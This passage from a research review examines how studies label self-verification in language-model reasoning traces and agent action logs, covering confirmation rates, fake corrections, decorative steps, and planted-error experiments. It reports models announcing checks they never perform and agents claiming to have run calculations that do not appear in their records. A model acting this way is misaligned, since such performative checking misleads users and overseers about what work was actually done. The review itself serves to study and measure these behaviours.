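The extraction prompt tells gpt-oss-120b to record a restated answer again each time, so the 90% cannot be read as a measure of empty checking. If a model writes "So the answer is 32" on one line and "Therefore, 32" on the next, the repetition counts as a confirmatory reflection, although the model has neither announced nor carried out a check. A complete second solution by another method also counts if it reaches the same number. Checks of intermediate results before the first answer do not count.

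Published token counts give a rough estimate of how long these reflections are. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 2,345 tokens after its first answer and gave 6.94 answers per trace, which makes about 5.9 reflections averaging around 395 tokens. Across all models and problem sets, the averages range from about 190 to about 2,250 tokens. An empty announcement such as "Let me verify. Yes, correct" takes about ten tokens, so such announcements cannot make up most of this text. Many of the reflections could still be empty, because a few long second solutions would raise the average.

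A good checker would also have a high confirmation rate if most first answers were right. On MATH500, 95.2% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers were right, so a perfect check should confirm at least that share. The share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected is more informative. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen3-8B got 18.8% of its first answers wrong, and reflection recovered a net 3.5 points, or about 19% of those errors. For the other seven models, the share was between 7% and 17%. Most wrong first answers therefore remained uncorrected after reflection. Empty checks would produce this result, but so would genuine recalculation within a mistaken approach.

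*Self-Verification Dilemma* examines checks made during the solution rather than after it. It used GPT-5, with the prompts described earlier, to label individual lines of traces from four models on four sets of mathematics problems. Reflective lines often made up a third or more of a trace. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflective lines were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

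A later experiment in the same project produced a quite different figure. GPT-5 classified about 10,000 whole episodes of rechecking, mostly a few lines before and after an announcement, and only about 70% were confirmatory. The researchers used different problems and discarded unclear cases, but the change of unit from lines to episodes could alone explain much of the gap. Suppose seven rechecks confirm a result and take five lines each, while three correct an error and take two lines each. Then 70% of the episodes are confirmatory, but so are 35 of the 41 lines, or 85%. A confirmation rate therefore means little without its unit, and neither of the project's rates shows how many confirmations involved any work.

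*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) goes further and treats the lack of change as proof that no checking occurred. It examines 1,704 steps in 314 traces that it classes as confabulated, during which the model's preferred answer never changed. The paper argues that if these steps were genuine verification, at least some of them should have led to a revision. This argument has some force, because if even 2% of the traces had contained a correction, there would have been about six. But a sound check of a right answer doesn't change it, and the absence of revisions is less surprising if the method for selecting the steps already favored stable answers.

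### Two passes over the same calculation

The difference between repeating a result and checking it is easiest to see when two traces work on the same problem, as in a pair printed in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. The models count the numbers up to 2003 that are divisible by 3, 23, 29 or 2003. They add up how many multiples each divisor has, then subtract how many numbers they counted twice, such as those divisible by both 3 and 23.

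One trace contains this line:

> 69*29 = 2001, so floor(2003 / 69) = 29. Correct.

A number divisible by both 3 and 23 is a multiple of 69. The model multiplies 69 by 29 and gets 2001. Another 69 would go past 2003, so there are 29 such numbers. The word "Correct" on line after line suggests that the model is going through an earlier solution again.

The other trace announces "Let me verify each step again" and deals with the same quantity like this:

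> Numbers divisible by 3 & 23: 29.

Here the model only restates the 29. If it had earlier miscounted and written 28, the multiplication in the first trace would have exposed the mistake, because 69 × 29 is still less than 2003. In the second trace, the model would have copied the 28, added it to the other counts, reached the same wrong total and written "Correct".

In the second trace, the model announces a check of every step and does check some of them. It adds the counts again (29 + 23 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 55) and redoes the subtraction from 824. This would catch a mistake in the addition but not in the divisions that produced the counts. Labeling the whole passage "verification" is therefore accurate only for the sums, and an annotator would have to compare the passage with the original solution to notice. GPT-5 labeled this episode "Unnecessary", which would fit the more thorough check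 equally well.

### Repetition after an answer

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* that models largely repeat themselves. They built a scheme of 17 mental processes and applied it to 277,534 paragraphs of mathematical reasoning, mainly from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled most of the paragraphs. The scheme has four kinds of reflection: reviewing the reasoning for errors (self-monitoring), explaining what caused a success or failure, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy.

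Chen, Wu and colleagues also compared answers before and after the "double-checks" that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often write once they have an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five were formatting corrections. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers write that in most cases the check largely repeats the earlier reasoning, but this finding rests on their reading, because they report counts of changed answers and not of repeated steps.

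They describe most of these checks as "shallow self-monitoring", but self-monitoring in their scheme can include substantial work. Their example comes from a geometry problem in which part of a triangle has an area of 288. After deriving an area of 588 for the whole triangle, the model calculates the part's area with a coordinate formula, gets 288, and notes that this matches. This tests the result against a condition in the problem, and the test could have failed. It counts as shallow only because it doesn't explain an error or change the strategy, but there was no error to explain.

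In another passage about the same problem, the check does fail. The model calculates from the coordinates of a drawing that "the entire triangle has area 81", which cannot be right if part of it has area 288. It works out that the coordinates are not to scale and starts again. The scheme counts this passage as deeper reflection. But in both passages the model calculates an area and compares it with a given fact, so the two checks are equally real and differ in their results.

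An experiment on 62 failed checks suggests that the models could often have done better. The researchers cut each trace off after the wrong answer and asked the model, with instructions and examples, to look for causes and alternatives, and it corrected 43 of the 62. Some of this success may be due to the second chance, because the experiment had no comparison in which the models simply tried again from the same point. The finding may also be dated. MiniMax-M2, a newer model tested separately, wrote relatively more self-monitoring in traces with correct answers, a pattern the researchers had not seen in the earlier models.

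Some indirect evidence suggests that later checks contain more than copies. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with 28 million tokens in each dataset. The traces with six answers covered about half as many problems as those with one, yet training on them raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points more. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces show a model several ways to approach a problem, though they didn't read the confirmations to test this explanation. If they are right, many of the confirmations contained new work.

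### Errors that models notice and keep

Measuring ignored errors takes a different method, because the researcher has to know that an error exists and then follow what the model does about it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *FoE*. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics and science problems, inserted a prompt pointing to an early error, and sorted the responses into three types. In a true correction, the model fixes the error; in a refusal, it leaves the error alone; and in a "fake correction", it edits the text but keeps reasoning from the original mistake.

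While the model was still on its first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals, which leaves less than 5% true. In a fake correction, the model states a change of course but doesn't make it, so an annotator that reads only the edited sentence would probably label it as backtracking. These rates apply to errors that the experimenters pointed out, so they don't show how often models find an error by themselves and then ignore it.

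Jiang and colleagues also measure the completeness of each reflection in a trace, which is the closest published measure of checks that a model begins and then drops. They return to the point just before the reflection and have the same model continue several times. A judge model picks the most thorough continuation and turns it into a checklist of corrective actions. Completeness is the share of this checklist that the original reflection covers.

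In Countdown, the checklist might require the model to recalculate the bracket, multiply by 4 and compare the product with 32. Version A would score zero. But the judge gives credit if the reflection "explicitly states or semantically entails" an action. A model that writes "Let me multiply this out again and compare it with 32. Yes, correct" has stated two of the three actions and might score 67% without doing either. Completeness fell by 68.2% between the first and last solutions of a Qwen model, but the model may have done less, announced less or both. The number of reflections that scored zero also can't be determined from this figure.

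Real work can also make an answer worse, which none of the four continuations covers. Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, calls it an "Oops Moment" when a needless reflection replaces a model's correct result with a wrong one. Studies disagree about how this harm compares with the benefits. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Kang and colleagues found that final answers were more accurate than first answers, at 70.8% against 67.9%. For the same model and contest, Jiang and colleagues excluded cases where both the first and later solutions were right. In the remaining cases, the solution changed from right to wrong 15.5% of the time and from wrong to right 5.4% of the time. The two results may be compatible, since a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit its first answer.

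### Rates that inherit the labeling error

A study must find the checks before it can report what share of them is superficial, so any errors in finding them affect its rates. The table shows how each study finds and sorts its material, and how it would treat an empty announcement.

| Study | What finds the checks | What sorts them | Where "Let me verify. Yes, correct" ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
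| Liu and colleagues | A list of phrases | Whether the final answer is right | Superficial only if the final answer is wrong, and only if a listed phrase appears |
| He and colleagues | Human readers | Whether the reflection leads to the right answer | Effective or useless, depending on the answer |
| Kang and colleagues | Nothing: a model finds answers instead | Whether the next answer differs | Confirmatory, if the model then restates its answer |
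| *Self-Verification Dilemma* | GPT-5, looking for explicit language | Whether the result changes | Confirmatory |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | The position after a first answer | Whether the answer becomes right or wrong | No change |
| Jiang and colleagues, completeness | A judge model, relying on obvious cues | Share of corrective actions covered | Low completeness |

No study puts empty announcements in a separate category. The results of Kang and colleagues and the before-and-after comparison by Chen, Wu and colleagues largely avoid the circularity because they depend on recognizing answers, not checks. The study by He and colleagues avoids most of it by using human readers. But these figures also provide the least information about the work done within a check.

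The choice of keywords alone can decide what a study finds. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list, while *The First Impression Problem* (2025), which studies why reasoning models overthink, uses just two English keywords, "Wait" and "But". The lists share no entries, so a trace could count as full of reflection under one list and as having none under the other.

In an extreme case, Yu and colleagues blocked the reflection markers and their models could still verify results, although a count of those markers would have been zero. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose by about two to three points on three of the four benchmarks and fell by 1.7 points on the other.

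A hypothetical example shows how far such errors could shift a confirmation rate. Suppose a set of traces contains 60 announced checks, of which 54 confirm a result and 6 correct one, and 40 unannounced checks, of which 20 confirm and 20 correct. The traces also contain 20 empty announcements that end in approval. Of the 100 real checks, 74% are confirmatory. An annotator that goes by wording would miss the 40 unannounced checks, count the 20 empty announcements, and report 74 out of 80, or 92.5%. Counting empty announcements that end in approval always raises the rate. Missing unannounced checks can raise or lower it, depending on how often those checks find errors, which nobody has measured.

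Human validation has not resolved this. For *Self-Verification Dilemma*, an expert labeled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. By the expert's labels, 428 of the 482 rechecks (89%) were confirmatory, which supports the published range. But the expert used the same categories as GPT-5, which don't distinguish rechecks that show work from empty ones. Based on these labels alone, anywhere from 0 to 89% of the rechecks could be empty. The sample also contained only steps that GPT-5 had labeled reflective, so the expert could not find any checks that GPT-5 had missed.

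The human labels in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* have a different weakness, which is that the researchers started from labels their annotation system had filled in and corrected those they thought were wrong. This probably raised their agreement with Gemini, as it seems to have done in *ReasoningFlow*. Agreement was good overall, with a kappa of 0.81, though the average over the 17 categories was only 0.59.

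## Whether a written check affects the answer

A guideline that requires visible work can establish only that the work appears in the trace. In Version B of the Countdown puzzle, the model multiplies out its expression and gets 32, but it might have given the same answer without the arithmetic, or even if the arithmetic had come to 34. The calculation shows a reader that the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. People want to know how the model got its answer when they read traces to oversee it or attribute a rise in accuracy to checking.

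### Altering the numbers in one step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed the True-Thinking Score, which estimates how much a single sentence of a trace affects the model's answer. They record the answer the model gives after its full trace. They then cut the trace off after the sentence they want to test, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer.

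Next they raise or lower the numbers in the sentence at random by 1, 2 or 3 and measure the probability again. If the sentence contains no numbers, they delete it. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in all those steps altered too. The question stays the same throughout.

The two changes in probability are

*N* = P(answer | intact context, original step) − P(answer | intact context, altered step)

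*S* = P(answer | altered context, original step) − P(answer | altered context, altered step)

and the score is the average of their absolute values:

TTS = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

*N* measures whether the step is necessary for the model to reach the answer when the earlier steps are intact. *S* measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. Because both use absolute values, a step also counts as used if it makes the model less likely to reach the answer.

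Suppose a problem asks for the value of (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model calculates 32 and then checks it backwards: "32 ÷ 4 = 8, 8 − 3 = 5, and 30 − 25 = 5." These invented figures show the probability of answering 32:

| | Original check | Altered check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier steps intact** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| **Earlier steps altered** | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. When the earlier steps are intact, the check seems to have almost no effect because the model already has its answer. The effect is much larger when the earlier arithmetic is wrong.

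### Steps that score close to zero

Zhao, Sun and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. This threshold is strict, since a step meets it only if the two changes in probability add up to 0.01 or less.

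The score does seem to reflect how much a step contributes to accuracy. When the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces and prompted the model again, it kept most of its accuracy. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

Self-verification steps can score low. In one problem, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds this to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the same expression to seven decimal places, which again rounds to 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The check is enacted, but it only repeats the last calculation with more digits, so it could not reveal a mistake in the geometry.

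It is harder to say how often checks are decorative. Zhao, Sun and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by type using verbal and structural cues, and counted a step as verification if it contained a cue such as "check", "verify" or "substitute". The arithmetic in Version C would count as calculation, the most common type among the low-scoring steps. The breakdown also gives the share of low-scoring steps that are verification, which doesn't show how often verification steps score low.

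### A sound check can leave the answer alone

The obvious objection to the score is that a confirmatory check should leave the answer unchanged. If a model already assigns 98% probability to the answer 32, a flawless check can raise that by at most two percentage points. We would therefore expect a low *N* from careful work on a problem the model has already solved.

Other measures are more exposed to this objection because they only consider the intact trace. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) stops correct traces after each step and has the model answer at once. Text after the point where the model needs no more reasoning counts as redundant, so if that point comes after 60 words of a 100-word trace, the redundancy is 40%. Any check in the last 40 words is redundant by definition, however thorough. The paper calls this informational redundancy and distinguishes it from computational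 redundancy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which removes steps to see whether the answer changes, acknowledges that if a model has several routes to an answer, its reasoning steps would look decorative even if it really reasons along each route.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar test, which replaced the text of steps that came after the model had apparently settled on an answer. Final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Those answers evidently did not depend on the replaced text, but the same objection applies.

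The altered context in the True-Thinking Score partly answers the objection. A check is meant to help when earlier work is wrong, and *S* measures whether it would. In the example above, the check only confirmed the answer in the original trace, but *S* alone raises its score far above the 0.005 threshold.

However, *S* can be close to zero for two different reasons. With its earlier steps altered, the model may solve the problem again from the question and give 32 with near certainty whatever the check contains, which makes the check unnecessary. Or it may follow the altered steps to a wrong answer and make no use of a correct check that it needed. For one low-scoring check of a trigonometric identity, the probability changed by about 6 × 10⁻¹² in the intact context and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the altered one. These changes are tiny, but they could occur with the probability near one or near zero.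 Publishing all four probabilities would resolve this.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues show that the second case occurs. They collected traces in which a model ignored its own correct check and followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer. They then adjusted the model's internal activations while it processed the check, in a direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At the best layer, this adjustment led the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The checks evidently contained useful information that the model had ignored.

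The altered context also differs from how a model would normally check its work. A model that had wrongly calculated 41 would check 41, but the altered context already contains a check of 32. The test therefore measures whether the model follows a correct check that contradicts its earlier steps, not whether it would have found the mistake by itself.

Small changes to numbers can miss the effect of a check that finds an error. Suppose the model tests (30 + 25 − 3) × 4, gets 208, writes that the target is 32 and tries another expression. If the researchers change 208 to 206 and 32 to 34, the numbers still don't match, so the mismatch can still lead the model to try another expression. The check could therefore score near zero even though it caused the model to abandon the first expression.

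The opposite error is also possible. "Yes, correct" contains no numbers, so the researchers would delete it. If the deletion makes the model less confident in its answer, the sentence scores above zero even though it contains no checking. A high score shows that a step had an effect, but not that the step checked anything.

### Planting a mistake

Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-3's solutions and let the model react on its own. The table shows how often "wait" followed, along with the signal detection measures *d′* and *c*, before and after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

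| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Here *d′* measures how well "wait" separates errors from correct steps, and a lower *c* means the model writes the word more readily in general. After reinforcement learning, 73.7% corresponds to a point 0.63 standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve, and 25.4% to a point 0.66 below it. The distance between these points gives *d′* = 1.29. They are almost equally far from the mean, so *c* is close to zero.

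Both figures changed during training. If the model had only become more likely to write "wait", whether or not a step was wrong, *c* would have fallen and *d′* would have stayed the same. Kou and colleagues had predicted a similar result before the experiment, with "wait" appearing more often after correct steps without becoming a better sign of errors. The rise in *d′* contradicts their prediction.

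The word "wait" is still weak evidence of an error in an ordinary trace, because most steps are correct. If one step in 20 contains an error and the rates in the table apply, then after reinforcement learning only about 13% of uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 11% in the base model.

The change also depends on how the model was trained. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, *d′* for any revision marker fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and *c* rose from −0.20 to −0.05. An annotator that treats "wait" as a sign of doubt would need separate calibration for each model and training stage.

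Kou and colleagues used only arithmetic errors and stopped looking after two sentences, so a model could write "wait", recheck the wrong line and carry on with the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, follow the model to its answer. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. There were three possible outcomes:

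- **Silent bypass:** the model ignores the error and reaches the right answer.
- **Self-correction:** it explicitly points out the error and recovers.
- **Error propagation:** it follows the error to a wrong answer.

| Problems | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
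| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma was most accurate on GSM8K and least accurate on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps constrain the answer more when a problem is hard for the model. They inserted different kinds of errors in GSM8K than in the other two collections, but the pattern also held across those two, where they used the same five kinds. A low True-Thinking Score on an easy problem may therefore be due more to the problem than to the check.

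Silent bypass is hard to interpret as checking. If the researchers insert "30 − 25 = 7" and the model continues with "5 + 3 = 8", it has used the right value without comment. It may have recalculated internally or reread the numbers in the question, and a label based on the text cannot show which.

Claude Haiku was also unreliable at separating silent bypass from self-correction. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% for the same 15,336 continuations. Two people then labeled 500 continuations independently and agreed on 97.4% of them. Their final labels matched the study's on only 76.0%, mostly because they chose silent bypass where the study's labels recorded self-correction.

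This is direct evidence that automated labels can overcount corrections. The mistake differs from labeling Version A as verification, though, because a silent bypass doesn't state a correction either. Perhaps the judge took the correct answer as evidence that the model had detected the error. The labels for error propagation are more reliable, since they depend mainly on whether the final answer is wrong, and they matched the human labels on 96.2% of the continuations.

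### Judging importance from the text

These experiments would be unnecessary if annotators could tell from the wording which checks matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can by comparing judgments of the text with each step's measured effect.

They measured the effect by resampling. At each point in a trace, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how many continuations reached the same final answer as the original trace. The advantage of a step is the change that it brings:

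advantage = P(same answer | trace including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 0.1.

The effect varied widely between two steps in one geometry solution. When the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again", the probability did not change. When it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had made a sign error in that point's coordinates. Du and colleagues consider the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. This slightly overstates their similarity, since only the second names a specific object to check. But neither quotation contains any calculation, so a guideline that requires visible work would exclude both, including the one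 that raised the probability.

For responses from Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning turned off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. Four Qwen models acted as judges, rating the importance of steps from the text. Du and colleagues scored the judges by how well they ranked consequential steps above the others. Even a perfect judge could not score 1 because the measured effects are themselves estimates, so they estimated a ceiling by using half of the resampled continuations to predict the results from the other half. The best judge scored about one ninth of this ceiling.

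Training helped mostly on responses with wrong answers, where specially trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On correct responses they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling between 0.51 and 0.64. Of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% in correct responses, only 8% to 16% were consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is simple to recognize.

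These results cover all kinds of steps, so they do not imply that checks are usually unimportant. In correct responses from the same model, steps that GPT-5.4-mini labeled as self-checking or managing uncertainty were rare but among the most likely to be consequential. A label can therefore indicate that one type of step matters more often than others, but not which steps of that type matter.

Advantage also understates the importance of habitual checks. Suppose a model has proposed (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 and nearly always tests its expressions. Of 50 continuations sampled before the test, 47 might reach a correct solution because they include the test. Of 50 sampled after the test has produced 208, 48 might. The advantage is only 0.02, even though the model would have submitted a wrong answer without the test. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a logically necessary step can have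 an advantage of zero. Some of the gap between judged and measured importance may therefore reflect how predictable a step is, which a reader cannot tell from one trace.

### Reconsidering without a change of mind

Researchers can also look for changes inside the network. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small model that reads another model's internal activations, to predict the final answer to multiple-choice questions at each point in a trace. They used the probe's confidence to estimate how settled the answer was. Separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the steps in which the reasoning model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization.

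In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the eventual answer is over 90% from the start, yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. In another, about Python, the model first follows the rules of Python 2, then identifies a difference in Python 3 and corrects itself. The probe's prediction changes at about the same time.

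The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions. Reconsiderations made up about 1.5% of the steps in these 215 responses and 3.3% in the others. For all three labels together, the rates were 2.0% and 4.5%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such passages usually express real uncertainty. They state that the passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence.

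The figures support a weaker claim. If the two groups were equally long, about 24% of the labeled passages would be in responses where the probe was confident from start to finish. Those responses may well be shorter, which would lower this share. But the other group also includes responses in which confidence began at 85%, so a response can belong to it without a large shift in confidence.

The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 points in the probability of the leading answer within ten steps of a passage labeled as reconsideration. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, these passages were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, but this did not hold for harder science questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the passages tended to come before the shifts instead. The results also changed substantially with the window size and threshold. A passage labeled as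 reconsideration is therefore some evidence that the model's answer was uncertain during the response, but weak evidence that its answer probabilities shifted at that point.

The labels are based on the text. If Gemini counted passages that announce a reconsideration without doing it, these rates include them, which could make any real link between reconsidering and changes in confidence look weaker.

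### What a label can certify

A well-made text label can reliably show whether a trace contains a recomputation or comparison, which result it concerns, and whether the written arithmetic is correct. A second reader can confirm this from the same passage. Such labels are enough to support a claim that a model writes out more checks after training than before.

Labeling the checks in a reasoning trace is not enough to show that they made the answers more accurate. To show that, researchers have to change or remove the checks and measure the effect on the answers, including in traces where the earlier work is wrong. Labels also can't show that no check took place, because a model may recover from an error without writing anything about it.

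Measures of influence cannot replace the label, since "Yes, correct" might affect an answer and a full recalculation might not. Testing whether a model's checks catch mistakes requires both the label and a measure of influence. A researcher could plant errors in some traces, leave matched copies intact, and let the model continue. Readers would then record whether the model recalculates the affected step and whether it reports a mismatch, and a program would record whether the final answer is right. In Countdown, a model that checks reliably would reject 208, accept 32, and show the multiplication in both cases.

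## Tool-using agents: labels and claims compared with action records

An agent that can run programs can check a Countdown expression by sending it to a Python interpreter, which returns 208 for (30 + 25 − 3) × 4. The action record logs the agent's tool calls and their outputs, so it contains both the command and the result. If the agent only writes "I ran the calculation and got 32", the record contains no matching command, and a reader can see that the agent never ran the calculation.

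Records of commands and outputs make enacted checks much easier to establish than in a trace that contains only text. The output also comes from the interpreter, so a model that expects 32 will still get 208 if that is what the code returns. But an annotator model benefits from these records only if its guideline directs it to them, and published guidelines differ in how firmly they do so.

### Counting a check only if it produces evidence

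Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* Ten agents each attempted the 89 tasks of the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark three times, and language-model judges labeled the 2,669 available runs.

In one run, the agent has to finish a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for computer-checkable proofs. It writes a full proof, runs the Coq compiler and lists the files. The compiler reports an error on line 13, and the compiled file is missing. The agent rewrites the faulty part and compiles again, this time without an error.

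The judges label each run in five steps:

1. They find the first complete solution, meaning the earliest one that the agent could have submitted, even if it is wrong. Plans and partial drafts do not count.
2. They record the tool call that completed it.
3. They decide whether the agent then "actively obtains external evidence" about at least one requirement of the task.
4. They isolate the first round of checks, which ends when the agent changes the solution in response.
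5. They classify the outcome from the command output as an error, a pass or no usable result.

The third step excludes unsupported statements such as "looks correct" and the command an agent uses to declare its task complete. Version A of the Countdown puzzle would therefore not count, however detailed its announcement. The rule does not require a checking phrase, so a test that the agent runs without comment would count.

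In the fifth step, the judges go by the output, not the agent's interpretation of it. If an agent prints a file that visibly violates a requirement, the judges record an error even if the agent overlooks the violation.

The judges are not given the official score. Luo and colleagues tested whether each solution was correct when the agent checked it. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh environment up to the point where the solution was complete, then ran the benchmark's own tests. This worked for 2,498 of the 2,549 runs they tried. In the Coq example, the first proof fails these tests, the agent's check exposes an error, and the final proof passes.

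### How far the judges can be trusted

The three judges were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3. Researchers reviewed and corrected the labels for 20 runs, and the judges' accuracy against these corrected labels was 86.67%, 76.67% and 83.33%, respectively. These percentages match 52, 46 and 50 correct labels out of 60, but no whole number of runs out of 20, so each percentage probably combines three labels per run: whether the agent completed a solution, whether it checked the solution, and how the check came out.

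The first two labels are nearly always "yes". Agents completed a solution in 96% of runs and failed to check it in only about a dozen. If the judges made all their errors on the third label, their accuracy on outcomes would be 60%, 30% and 50%. Their agreement with one another makes this worst case unlikely. All three gave the same answers to these questions in 85.16% of the runs they all labeled, compared with about a quarter expected by chance. They agreed on where the first solution was complete in 74.29% of runs. A majority vote settled 96.03% of runs, and DeepSeek's labels decided the rest.

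None of these figures measures how the judges label a check that an agent announces but doesn't carry out. A random sample of 20 runs would most likely include no run in which an agent completed a solution without checking it, so the judges' specificity for checking is unknown.

The judges return the location of the solution but not of the check, and their prompt forbids them to add evidence. If the output format also required the step number of the first check, a script could confirm that the agent ran a command at that step.

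### Frequent checks and missed errors

The table gives the main results as averages over the ten agents.

| Question | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| If the solution was incorrect, did the check expose an error? | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| If the check exposed an error, was the solution incorrect? | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| If the solution was correct, did it pass the check? | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
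| If the solution passed, was it correct? | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
| If the check exposed an error in an incorrect solution, was the final solution correct? | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

All the agents ran in the same software, whose basic prompt does not tell them to verify their work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that other software might produce a different rate of checking.

Only about half of the solutions that passed were correct, but this figure depends heavily on how many first solutions were correct. On average, 31.93% were, so a pass raised the chance that a solution was correct from about a third to about a half. If 80% of first solutions had been correct, about 90% of those that passed equally good checks would have been correct. The 61.43% figure is a better measure of the checks because it covers only incorrect solutions.

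Luo and colleagues call the 61.43% an error detection rate, but it includes errors visible in the output that the agent overlooked, so agents may have noticed a smaller share. The figure also covers only the first round of checks, and agents may have found more errors in later rounds. Average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first and final solutions. Multiplying out each agent's rates suggests that repairs after an error in the first round account for 18 or 19 of these points. Much of the rest probably comes from agents later fixing incorrect solutions that had passed the first round.

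The checks of the four most successful agents exposed errors in 49% to 58% of their incorrect solutions, compared with 63% to 72% for the six weaker agents. The stronger agents may make subtler errors, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean that an agent checks less carefully.

### A check that is real but too weak

Luo and colleagues' rule ensures that a check took place, but not that it was adequate. The judges count a command as a check even if it only displays a file or confirms that the file exists, as long as the agent uses it to inspect its work. They also count a narrow check as a pass if the one property it tests is correct.

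Suppose the agent in the Coq example had only listed its proof file. The judges would record a check and a pass because the file exists, even though the proof does not compile. A comparable check in Countdown would confirm that (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 uses each of the four numbers once, although its value is 208. The 99.53% figure therefore combines full tests with brief looks at a file, and the published rates do not separate them.

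In the same paper, Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard for training. They let a weaker agent complete a solution and then had a stronger model take over, with instructions on how to verify it. Under these instructions, a file's existence or a successful compilation counts as supporting evidence only if the stronger model cannot test the required behavior more directly. The evidence must be newer than the last relevant change to the solution, and a check must not take its expected result from the program it tests.

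Annotators could use these conditions to assign a second label for whether a check was adequate. The action record contains most of what they would need, including the order of edits and tests.

Training on the stronger model's demonstrations raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. Better checking may explain only part of this, because the models' first solutions improved too, by an average of 5.5 points.

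### Recovery without acknowledgment

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) labels corrections instead of checks. Its dataset contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 traces of agents operating websites and desktop applications. For each error, annotators specify an observable state that would show the agent has resolved it. They record a recovery at the first step where the trace shows this state, whether or not the agent acknowledges the error.

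In one trace, an agent searching for a flight clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA". At the next step it recognizes the problem, and three steps later it reopens the airline's website to resume the search. The annotators record recognition and recovery separately, so they don't count an agent as having recovered if it only writes "I clicked on the wrong field".

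Agents recovered from 725 of the errors. In 172 of these recoveries (24%), the annotators found no point where the agent recognized its mistake. A labeler who required the agent to admit the error in words would miss even more recoveries, because Duan and colleagues also count a targeted correction as recognition. Most backtracking rules for text-only traces depend on explicit words and would have this problem.

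However, a recovery does not show that the agent checked anything. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has enough information to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages before eventually selecting the right one. It escaped an unproductive loop, but it may not have examined its own work to do so. Duan and colleagues count such a result regardless of what led to it. Showing that a check led to a correction requires linking their label to Luo and colleagues' label, which marks a check whatever its result.
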